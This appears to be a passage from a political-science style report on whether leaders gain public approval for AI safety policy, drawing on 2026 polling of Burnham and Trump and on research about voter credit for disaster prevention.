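So Sunak drew attention to a subject where the opposition's position was closer to the public's. In Petrocik's theory, raising an issue helps the side that voters trust to handle it, and hosting a summit does not make voters trust a leader with it.

In July 2024 the Conservatives won 121 seats and under 24% of the vote, the worst result in the party's history. In their manifestos, Labour promised its binding rules and the Conservatives promised £1.5 billion for computing power, partly to support research into safe uses of AI, but AI hardly figured in the campaign. The Conservatives were already far behind, so the defeat doesn't show that Bletchley hurt Sunak, but it does show how little a successful summit can do for a leader whom voters have turned against for other reasons.

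### Burnham was popular before the change on AI

Burnham's case looks more promising. On 24 November Mahmood (2026), in *Andy Burnham records his highest favourability rating so far as Prime Minister*, reported for the left-wing site Left Foot Forward that 41% of Britons viewed the prime minister favourably. This was two months after the UN speech. The whole series gives a different impression:

| Ipsos survey | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net |
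|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 32% | 31% | +1 |
| 21–27 August 2026 | 40% | 27% | +13 |
| 6–9 November 2026 | 41% | 34% | +7 |

Burnham gained eight of the nine points between July and August, when he had said almost nothing about AI. He had become prime minister on 20 July, according to Times Higher Education's *University staff back Burnham over Starmer but Greens hold allure* (2026), and new leaders are usually more popular at first. From August to November, his favourable share rose by one point, well within the margin of error, while his unfavourable share rose by seven, which is probably outside it. His net rating was therefore lower in November than in August, even though his favourable rating was at its highest.

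YouGov's surveys suggest the same timing. *The public are divided on Andy Burnham* (YouGov, 2026), published in July, found opinion split. *Andy Burnham's popularity surges as Labour overtakes Reform in the polls* (Beadman, 2026) reported that by late August his net rating was +13, the highest for any prime minister since Boris Johnson in May 2020. In *Political favourability ratings, November 2026* (YouGov, 2026), Burnham was still the country's most popular politician.

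Other party leaders' ratings are a partial check on the national mood. Between the August and November Ipsos surveys, the favourable share fell from 26% to 22% for Nigel Farage of Reform UK, from 23% to 17% for Ed Davey and from 19% to 15% for Zack Polanski of the Greens, while Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, went from 27% to 28%. By holding steady, Burnham did better than most of his rivals. The surveys don't connect this to AI, although someone who believes that AI leadership wins approval could say that it slowed the end of his honeymoon. Labour's position in the polls may also have helped him, since a governing party that is ahead tends to make its leader look good. Labour had begun to overtake Reform in August and led by eight points in mid-October, according to Ipsos' *Labour now lead by 8 points with the Conservatives in second place* (2026).

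The November survey was also too early to measure reactions to the most prominent part of Burnham's AI policy. Burnham told MPs about human control and announced the cabinet committee three weeks later, after the cyberattack on the benefits system. December's ratings will cover that period, but they will mix any credit for the policy with blame for the attack or sympathy for the government. Ipsos could separate these by asking people what they had heard about Burnham and AI before asking what they thought of it.

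### Trump's change of tone

Donald Trump did the opposite of leading on AI safety for most of 2026, so his ratings are a test of whether neglecting it lowers a leader's approval. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that on 14 September, after the heads of AI companies had spent the weekend asking for regulation, Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and described "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Few Americans agreed with him, and two weeks later Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 91% thought guardrails for AI were important and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

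Trump changed his position in stages. Later in September, he gathered technology executives for an AI summit and argued that companies should regulate themselves. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as an understanding on voluntary safeguards that Trump called "morally binding". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. In early November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) that Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

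Talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, followed in Shenzhen later that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

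The change was partial. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Voters who wanted binding rules had no more reason to be satisfied than they had in September.

### Ratings of Trump's AI policy

Four pollsters asked about Trump's handling of AI between August and November. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) has the earliest result and is the only one to show a trend. In that survey, 57% said the president had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March. It came out on the day of the "hoax" post, so Trump's rating on AI was already getting worse before the post. UMass Poll's *Over Two-thirds of Americans Disapprove of President Trump's Handling of Iran War* (2026)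 reports his overall approval for August, and Ipsos (2026) reports it for November.

| Poll | Group | Trump on AI: approve / disapprove | No clear view on AI | Trump overall: approve / disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll, August | Adults | 23% / 57% (well / poorly) | 20% | 32% / – |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Likely voters | 19% / 52% | 29% | 37% / 61% |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | Americans | 33% / 52% | 15% | – |
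| Reuters/Ipsos, November | Registered voters | 26% / 56% | 18% | 36% / 63% |

EconoTimes took the November AI rating from a report in The Independent. The overall rating beside it is from the Reuters/Ipsos post-election survey of 6 to 9 November.

Campaigners are most likely to quote the mid-September poll, because its 19% is the lowest figure, but its results sheet does not name the pollster. The best clue to who ran it is its format, which closely matches AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026), a set of January results from the AI Policy Institute. Both open with nearly the same sentence about an online sample "fielded over web panels". Both also weight respondents by whether they passed attention checks, split the answers into Democrats, Republicans and independents, and put the question on Trump's approval before those on AI. The institute probably ran the September poll too, though another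 client of the same survey firm could have used the same template. If it did, the pollster had an interest in the outcome. However, the question was neutral, and the sample doesn't look tilted against Trump, because his overall approval of 37% matches what Reuters/Ipsos found among registered voters in August.

Did the softer tone help? Approval of Trump's AI policy rose from 19% to 26% between September and November, but disapproval rose too, from 52% to 56%. Fewer people were unsure in the later poll, which could reflect either the passage of time or the way each pollster offered that answer. Leaving out everyone without a clear view makes the figures easier to compare:

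September: 19 ÷ (19 + 52) ≈ 27% approve

November: 26 ÷ (26 + 56) ≈ 32% approve

The five-point difference is between polls by different pollsters of different groups of voters. Navigator's figures give 39% by the same calculation, from a survey taken a month before Trump said he did not mind guardrails. The ratings show no steady recovery to credit to the change of tone.

### Whether the AI rating is more than party loyalty

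Many people approve or disapprove of everything a president does. If the AI rating measured only that, it would match overall approval within each party. *Trump and AI* allows a check, because the same people answered both questions:

| Group | Approve of Trump overall | Approve on AI | Disapprove on AI | Not sure on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4% | 4% | 86% | 10% |
| Independents | 32% | 15% | 50% | 36% |
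| Republicans | 77% | 40% | 18% | 42% |

Democrats approved of Trump's AI policy at the same rate as they approved of him overall. Republicans' approval was 37 points lower on AI, mostly because more of them answered "not sure". Only 18% of Republicans disapproved of his AI policy, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of him overall. His low approval on AI thus comes less from Republican disapproval than from Republicans having no opinion.

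In the same poll, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while 42% thought Trump put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. Many must have disagreed with what they saw as Trump's priority without disapproving of the policy. Party loyalty seems to have protected him, or else they didn't care enough about the issue to form a judgment.

Leaders may also influence what their supporters think of AI. Navigator Research found that Republicans' view of AI improved from 47% favourable and 48% unfavourable in September to 54% and 39% in October, while Trump was loudly defending the technology. Subgroup results are noisy, and older men's opinions improved by even more, so the shift may have other causes. But political scientists have often found that voters adopt the positions of leaders they already support. A leader who moves first on AI safety could also benefit from this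 by making the party's voters care about the issue, though that would change their opinion of AI rather than of the leader.

The AI rating reflects more than party. In the November Reuters/Ipsos results, registered voters' approval of Trump ranged from 41% on immigration and crime to 21% on inflation. His approval on AI was 26%, between the economy (29%) and the cost of living (23%). AI was one of his weaker subjects, but far fewer people disapproved of him on AI than on the economy (67%), because so many had no view on AI.

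### What happened to Trump's overall approval

If dismissing AI risk had lost Trump much support, his overall approval should have dropped after 14 September. Reuters/Ipsos polls put it at 37% among registered voters in late August and 36% in early November. The margins of error were 3.3 and 2.7 points, so the polls could have missed a change of up to about four points, but not a larger one.

Other pollsters did find declines. AP-NORC (2026) measured 33% approval in July and 31% on 24 to 28 September. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, published on 23 September, reported 33%, the worst result in 16 surveys, and an 11-point fall among Republicans in a month. That drop is the best evidence for the view that the "hoax" post hurt Trump among Republicans.

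Prices and the war with Iran are strong alternatives to AI as explanations for the fall in Trump's approval. In AP-NORC's surveys, approval of his handling of the economy fell from 32% in July to 26% in September, three times the fall in his overall rating. According to UMass Poll, his approval among Republicans dropped by 14 points between March and August, before the AI companies issued their warnings. Zapler lists AI with tariffs, the war and the economy as subjects on which the president defied public opinion, and calls the war the most consequential.

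The talks with Xi did not bring a visible gain either. YouGov's *Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving* (2026) covers a survey of 20 to 23 November, just after Trump's trip, which found his net approval at a new low and Americans divided over the meeting with Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Outages in air traffic and other technology were in the news at the same time, so they may have hidden a slight gain from the talks. Still, few AI initiatives will get more publicity than a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents.

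Pollsters could have better tested the effect of the "hoax" post by asking the same people about Trump in early and late September, and checking whether those who had read about the post changed their minds more than those who had not. No pollster seems to have published such a survey.

### Research on national status and foreign trips

Success abroad may help leaders at home if people take pride in their country's standing and think better of whoever raises it. The American political scientists Ryan Powers and Jonathan Renshon tested this in *International Status Concerns and Domestic Support for Political Leaders* (2023). In survey experiments, they assigned people at random to receive different information about their country's international status, then compared how much each group supported the leader. They found that status affects how people judge a leader. Random assignment allowed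 them to establish cause and effect, which before-and-after polls cannot do.

As with the experiments on credit claiming, the result may not carry over to real events, because many people never hear the news. Navigator found that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about Trump's AI summit and the executive order he signed there, which officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Suppose, to use an invented figure, that reading about a gain in national standing raises a leader's approval by 5 points. If the other 41% heard about a summit, and half of them believed it had raised the country's standing, the gain for the leader would be

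5 × 41% × 50% ≈ 1 point

That would be worth having, but an ordinary poll would not detect it. It also depends on people seeing AI safety as a matter of status. Britons may feel proud that other governments consult the AI Security Institute, or they may regard the institute as a technical service, like weather forecasting.

Studies of real trips are less encouraging than experiments. In *The Impact of Televised Speeches and Foreign Travel on Presidential Approval* (1989), Dennis Simon and Charles Ostrom compared American presidents' approval with their travel and major broadcasts, and found that going abroad did not reliably make presidents more popular. The effect of a trip is hard to isolate because presidents choose when to travel, and may do so when things are going badly at home.

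Leaders may gain more approval in the countries they visit than at home. In *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021), Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush studied foreign visits by 15 leaders from nine countries. They compared people who happened to answer a survey just before a visit began with people who answered just after, using 32,456 respondents in 38 host countries. Approval of the visiting leader rose, especially where the news media covered the visit well. This fits the view that leaders are rewarded for leading on AI abroad rather than at home. The method would also suit a study of AI summits. If a survey is already under way when a summit opens, researchers can compare people interviewed a day or two apart, before other events have much time to affect their answers.

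### The Apollo programme

The American moon landings are the standard example of a country winning prestige by getting somewhere first. When President John F. Kennedy proposed the programme in 1961, Gallup asked Americans whether they would spend an estimated $40 billion on it, and 33% said yes and 58% said no. Through most of the 1960s, more people thought the government was spending too much on space than too little.

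The moon landing coincided with a rise in presidential approval. Gallup measured Richard Nixon's approval at 58% in mid-July 1969 and 65% at the end of the month, after Apollo 11 had returned. Nixon also set off on a world tour that week and had begun to withdraw troops from Vietnam, so the landing may not explain the whole rise. Any benefit from the landing also went to a president who had not started the programme. Kennedy had promised the landing, and Lyndon Johnson had secured the money for it.

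Apollo resembles AI safety in its motives and its delays. Kennedy privately told NASA's administrator "I'm not that interested in space", and wanted above all to beat the Soviet Union. The work of a testing institute, like Apollo, may produce results years after its founder has left office, as Sunak has found. But hundreds of millions of people watched the moon landing live, whereas the public sees nothing when a testing institute succeeds and a dangerous model is released a little safer or later. AI that proves theorems or cures a disease is closer to Apollo than AI safety is, and whoever is in office at the time may get the credit for that too.

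### Britain's early Covid vaccines

Britain began vaccinating the public against Covid on 8 December 2020, before any other Western country, and was soon far ahead of its neighbours. In YouGov's polls, Boris Johnson's Conservatives went from roughly level with Labour in early January 2021 to 13 points ahead in early March. In May they won Hartlepool, a parliamentary seat Labour had held since it was created in 1974. Vaccines were widely thought to be the main cause, though not the only one, since Johnson had also set out a plan to end the lockdown and the March budget had extended support for wages.

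This is the strongest case for a reward at home, and it resembles AI safety in two ways. The government was protecting the public from a danger most people took seriously, and much of the success depended on early decisions by experts and officials. Being first also mattered in itself, because newspapers reported British and EU dose counts side by side, so voters knew Britain was ahead.

However, people benefited from the vaccine personally. More than 30 million Britons had received a dose by the end of March, and each of them could connect it with seeing relatives again. AI safety offers no benefit that personal. The nearest equivalent would be an AI-assisted attack that crippled hospitals in France and Germany while British ones kept running because the AI Security Institute had found the weakness in time. So far, Burnham has instead faced an attack on Britain's own benefits system.

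### Australia's social media ban

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is the closest of the three comparisons to an AI law. It was the first national law of its kind, and Parliament passed it in November 2024 over the objections of large American technology companies. YouGov found that 77% of Australians supported it, up from 61% in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later promoted it at the UN, and Denmark and Malaysia soon announced similar limits.

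Albanese got no obvious reward. Newspoll, the country's best-known political poll, still had his Labor government narrowly behind the opposition in January and February 2025. Labor then recovered and won a large majority in May, but the campaign was mainly about the cost of living, doubts about the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, and the effects of Trump's return to office. Dutton had promised an age limit before Albanese did, and the opposition voted for the law, so Australians who cared about it had little reason to prefer one party over the other because of it.

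The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Four days later, gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The government's response dominated politics for weeks, so polls from that period cannot show what voters thought of the ban.

Like an AI law, the ban restrains powerful foreign companies and is popular across party lines, but it should be much easier to turn into approval. Parents could see whether their children's accounts had disappeared, and most had an opinion about teenagers and phones long before a politician raised the subject. A law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities would change nothing parents could check at home, so Albanese's lack of a visible gain is discouraging for leaders who hope such a law will make them popular.

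## Why political credit for AI safety is often small or short-lived

When an AI safety law works, voters usually see no evidence that it did. Governments have the same problem with flood defences, and political scientists have much better data on those than on AI.

### Voters rarely see the harm that a policy prevented

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US government disaster spending with votes in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control, and checked whether the president's party gained votes where spending had risen. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so neither a county's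 usual loyalties nor a bad year for the president's party could explain the result.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly below zero and too small to distinguish from chance. Yet each $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. The $15 is an average, and the next project might save less if governments do the most urgent ones first. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

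Healy and Malhotra also looked for the reason. The size of a preparedness project did not seem to matter, since voters were no more grateful for large projects than for small ones. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. This is discouraging for AI safety, because safer models are a shared benefit that a government cannot pay out to individuals.

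Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the main challenge to this study in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or refused to, and governors who had made the same choice about relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In real elections, voters also approved nine of eleven state referendums on disaster prevention held at general elections between 1990 and 2022.

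Both studies can be right. Everyone in the survey read about the governor's spending, whereas few people in a real county know what their government has spent on flood control. In the formula for votes, prevention may have a high N (the net share of informed voters it wins over) but a very low K (the share who know about it and give the leader credit). Politicians may lower K further by not advertising what they have done. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research showing that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

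A leader might earn more credit for prevention by making it visible. Project Impact, a programme from Bill Clinton's presidency, offers a hint of this. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats' vote between 1996 and 2000 changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere, though they warn that other differences between the counties might explain this. A testing institute could similarly publish the dangers it finds and the changes that developers make. But some findings would help attackers, and developers who voluntarily give the institute access might object to the publicity.

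Publicity would not help if voters distrusted the leader's motives. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models politicians who know their own motives and voters who do not. The voters are fully rational and certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but they still re-elect them at very high rates. Gilens and colleagues found little sign of this distrust, since the people they surveyed did not consider corruption a strong reason to prefer relief. Distrust may be a bigger problem for AI policy. Rivals attacked Bores, for example, because a group funded by Anthropic supported him.

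### The election may come before the result

Many of the benefits of AI safety will arrive after the leader responsible has left office, but the disaster data do not support this delay as the explanation for the lack of reward. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. These reduced damage about as well as other projects, and voters ignored them too.

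Delay does more harm by changing what leaders decide. In *Leadership and Pandering*, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) modelled a leader who wants re-election and knows more than voters about which policy will work. Voters want a competent leader but cannot observe competence directly. They see what the leader chose, but may not learn before the election whether the choice was right. A leader panders by choosing a popular policy despite having evidence against it.

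A simplified version with invented numbers shows when this benefits a leader. A company wants to release a free AI medical assistant that millions of people are waiting for. The leader can allow it or impose a rule that delays it for a year of testing. Voters think there is a 70% chance that the assistant is safe. They also think that half of all leaders are competent and always judge such evidence correctly, while the other half are right 80% of the time. They expect leaders to act on their own reading of the evidence.

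A competent leader imposes the rule only when the assistant is dangerous, which is 30% of the time. A less competent leader sometimes gets it wrong, and imposes the rule 38% of the time:

30% × 80% + 70% × 20% = 38%

Voters who see the rule but never learn whether it was needed therefore put the chance that the leader is competent at

30 ÷ (30 + 38) ≈ 44%

If the leader allows the release and they learn nothing more, they put it at

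70 ÷ (70 + 62) ≈ 53%

So the rule makes the leader look worse even though voters are reasoning correctly. If voters learn that the leader was right, their estimate of the chance that the leader is competent rises to about 56%, whichever choice the leader made. If they learn that the leader was wrong, it drops to zero, because competent leaders in this example never make mistakes.

Now suppose that the leader is competent and knows that the assistant is dangerous. If the leader imposes the rule, there is only a 10% chance that voters will learn before the election that it was needed, since nobody gets hurt. If the leader allows the release, there is a 30% chance that they will learn it was a mistake. Voters then choose whichever candidate is more likely to be competent:

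| Chance that the challenger is competent, in voters' view | Leader's chance of winning with the rule | Leader's chance of winning without it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 70% |
| 54% | 10% | 0% |

In an even race, the leader does much better by releasing a dangerous AI assistant. Against a weak challenger, the leader can look a little worse and still win, and only has to avoid a proven mistake. Against a strong challenger, the leader can win only if voters find out that the leader was right, which can't happen if the leader releases the assistant.

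Real presidents have behaved somewhat like this. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* describes later work by Canes-Wrone and Shotts, who found that presidents with approval well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. By this logic, Burnham, whose party led by eight points in October 2026, could risk an unpopular AI rule. So could Sunak, who was far behind in 2023 and had little to lose, but he promised not to rush to regulate. The model leaves out other things a leader may care about, such as investment and party unity.

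The same example shows how to remove the incentive to pander. In an even race, the rule becomes the better choice once the chance that voters learn the truth with the rule and the chance that they learn it without the rule add up to more than 100%. If an unsafe release would cause visible harm before the election 95% of the time, the leader wins 5% of the time without the rule and 10% with it. A trusted testing institute could also make the rule the better choice, without anyone being harmed. If its published evidence convinced voters 75% of the time that the rule was needed, the leader would win 75% of the time with the rule and 70% without it.

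Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts found that a leader may have an electoral reason to choose a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters. For example, a leader who is behind could gamble on an unnecessary rule if voters would learn its result much sooner than the result of doing nothing.

AI rules are generally popular, so the example applies mainly to rules that take something away from voters, such as a product they want or a promised investment. When the rule itself is popular, a leader may instead pander by adopting it even though advisers think it will do little, because voters are unlikely to find out. Stanford GSB (2011) sums up the advice for a politician in this position as "When in doubt, do the popular thing."

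### Rivals adopt the same position

When a leader finds a popular position on AI, other politicians may soon adopt it too, as happened when Lasher and Bores converged in Manhattan. Two governors who became more sceptical of data centres in 2026 illustrate the benefits and limits of convergence for the politician who changes position.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed a 20-year tax break for large data centres in 2015 and still called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. He changed his position the following year, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). On 30 June 2026, he called for a ban on AI data centres in rural neighbourhoods and an end to the tax break. In August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the grid, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental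 regulator to stop issuing permits for them.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, already wanted a moratorium and predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as the election was over. She beat him on 3 November. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and by 16 November permitting had resumed.

Abbott moved towards his rival's position, but many voters had reason to doubt that he meant it. Mahajan and Goldenstein (2026), in *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center donors*, found that about $5 million of the $9 million came from donors who develop, own or operate data centres, and the rest from people and groups with indirect ties. According to ABC News' *Texas Democrats see data centers as a winning issue* (2026), Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, called the governor's promises "smoke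 and mirrors". Miller had a grudge, because he had lost his primary to a challenger Abbott backed. Even so, a leader who has spent a decade promoting an industry will find it hard to copy an opponent who has attacked it.

Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had also welcomed data centres. In July, *Where Shapiro and Garrity stand on Pennsylvania data centers* (Huangpu, 2026) reported that he and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had become less enthusiastic as public frustration grew. By late August, Shapiro had taken a tougher stance, according to *Data Centers Are ‘Redefining’ Midterm Races Across Pennsylvania* (Jaxon White, 2026). He won easily, but *Josh Shapiro wins second term as Pennsylvania governor* (Couloumbis and White, 2026) notes that Garrity had been a long shot from the start.

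So both governors changed position, but only one won. Party explains the difference at least as well as data centres do, since 2026 was a wave election for the Democrats. *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) attributes the Texas result partly to anger over data centres, but nobody has measured how much that anger contributed. Shapiro's earlier position may still hurt him. *Will Josh Shapiro's Data Center Past Haunt his Political Future?* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) describes growing scrutiny of his reversal as he prepares for a possible presidential run. In a Democratic primary, he could face rivals who never welcomed data centres, and being a Democrat would no longer give him an advantage.

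On AI safety itself, Labour's record in Britain is the best example of convergence. In June 2023, the month Sunak announced the Bletchley summit, Labour's digital spokesperson, Lucy Powell, said that developers of advanced AI should need a licence, as makers of medicines do. In office, the party moved towards Sunak's position. Anyone who voted Labour in 2024 to get binding AI rules still did not have them more than two years later.

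When rivals adopt the first mover's position, the first mover gains fewer votes from it, but the policy can benefit. If every serious candidate supports testing frontier models, the law will probably survive no matter who wins. Leaders might accept that tradeoff if they sincerely want the law, but not if they only want votes.

### Others share the credit, and voters forget

International agreements divide the credit further, because every government that signs can claim some of it. The country that hosts the summit can claim more than the others, but only until another country hosts the next one under a different name.

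Successors can also end a policy before its benefits are clear. On 28 February 2001, George W. Bush's administration cancelled Project Impact, a Clinton programme that had helped the Seattle area prepare for earthquakes. A strong earthquake struck the area the same day. People credited the programme with limiting the damage, but Clinton had already left office. AI policy has been just as easy to undo or rename. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Starmer renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute.

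Even without a hostile successor, public attention fades. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real fall may be smaller, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it. If people who lived through a flood can lose interest in flood protection within three years, voters may also forget that a prime minister hosted an AI safety summit.

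Gratitude for help that people have received lasts longer, but not by much. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the German government's generous response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 gained Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats about seven points in the affected areas at the election the following month. A quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none of it in 2009. Still, Schröder won narrowly in 2002, so short-lived credit can be enough if it comes shortly before an election. Leaders usually cannot time credit for AI safety this way, because they do not know when the danger will appear.

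### Whether AI-enabled attacks will change this

AI safety has lacked a harm that voters can see while the leader is still in office, but the events of autumn 2026 may provide one. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was attacked on Thursday 26 November, and officials took its online services down as a precaution. The following Monday, Burnham told MPs that it was "an AI-enabled attack", according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) adds that Canada made a similar statement that same day about a breach of its export-permit system.

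Many Britons noticed this attack directly. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that the site for the main working-age benefit, which millions of people use, came back after six days, while online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down. The department said it was making regular payments as normal. But some claimants reported missed or delayed money, and 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026).

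In the medical assistant example, such attacks make voters more likely to learn before the election that a leader was too relaxed about AI, which gives leaders a stronger reason to act early. The attacks also make prevention more like relief. Restoring a pensioner's missing payment helps one person directly, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward this kind of spending. Quickly paying people who missed payments would probably earn Burnham more gratitude than the review he ordered of every department's cyber defences.

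It is less clear whether voters will reward Burnham for having warned about AI at the UN in September or blame him for being in charge in November. Research on American storms gives some support to both possibilities. In *Make It Rain?* (2011), John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded more strongly to what those leaders did about it. When a governor asked for federal help and the president refused, the governor gained votes and the president lost them. Voters can therefore distinguish a politician who tried to act from one who did not, at least when their dispute is public. But an opposition leader whose demands for better defences had been ignored would be in a position more like the governor's than a prime minister is.

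Burnham has some protection from blame because he had been in office for only four months, but he inherited the problem from his own party. In January 2026, Starmer's government admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it would miss its target of fixing known weaknesses by 2030. A separate plan to protect the wider economy has been delayed repeatedly, and officials now hope to publish it on 9 December. An opponent could argue that Labour knew about the danger and did too little.

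The cause of the attack could also take attention away from frontier AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on such threats, had said shortly before that AI-assisted attacks were rising but were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that organisations needed to take basic security measures. The government has not explained who the attackers were or how they used AI. Voters may conclude that the department should have had better passwords and newer software, in which case the attack would win little support for a leader who wants to test frontier models.

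Voters' first impressions may be hard to correct. After Katrina, the federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief for the Gulf Coast, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters had already formed their opinion from early coverage of the mishandled rescue. The war in Iraq and the financial crisis also hurt the party, so Katrina alone cannot explain those defeats.

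Attacks can also have little political effect. On 12 May 2017, less than four weeks before a general election, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Labour blamed the Conservative government for neglecting the health service's computers. Ten days after the attack, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in Manchester, and the campaign turned to terrorism, policing and the cost of social care. The Conservatives lost their majority, but few people have attributed that to WannaCry.

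Living through a disaster also does not reliably make people support prevention. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study in which Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that opposition to preparedness spending came from a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of experience with disasters. A claimant who could not log in for six days may not want tougher AI rules unless someone convincingly explains how they would have helped.

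Researchers could test for credit and blame fairly cheaply by describing the attack to a large sample of Britons, divided at random into three groups. One group would also be told that Burnham had warned about AI two months earlier, another that the government had admitted in January that its defences were failing, and the third neither fact. If hearing about the warning raised approval of Burnham, leaders would have a good reason to speak up early. They would have a reason to keep quiet until they had something to show if it lowered approval because people thought he had known and not acted.

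An attack's political effect on a leader may change with time in office. A new prime minister can present an attack as proof that the warnings were right and that predecessors were careless. Burnham now chairs the cabinet committee on AI himself, so voters will find it easier to hold him responsible for what happens next. If defences ordered by the committee stop a second attack, most voters will probably never hear about it.
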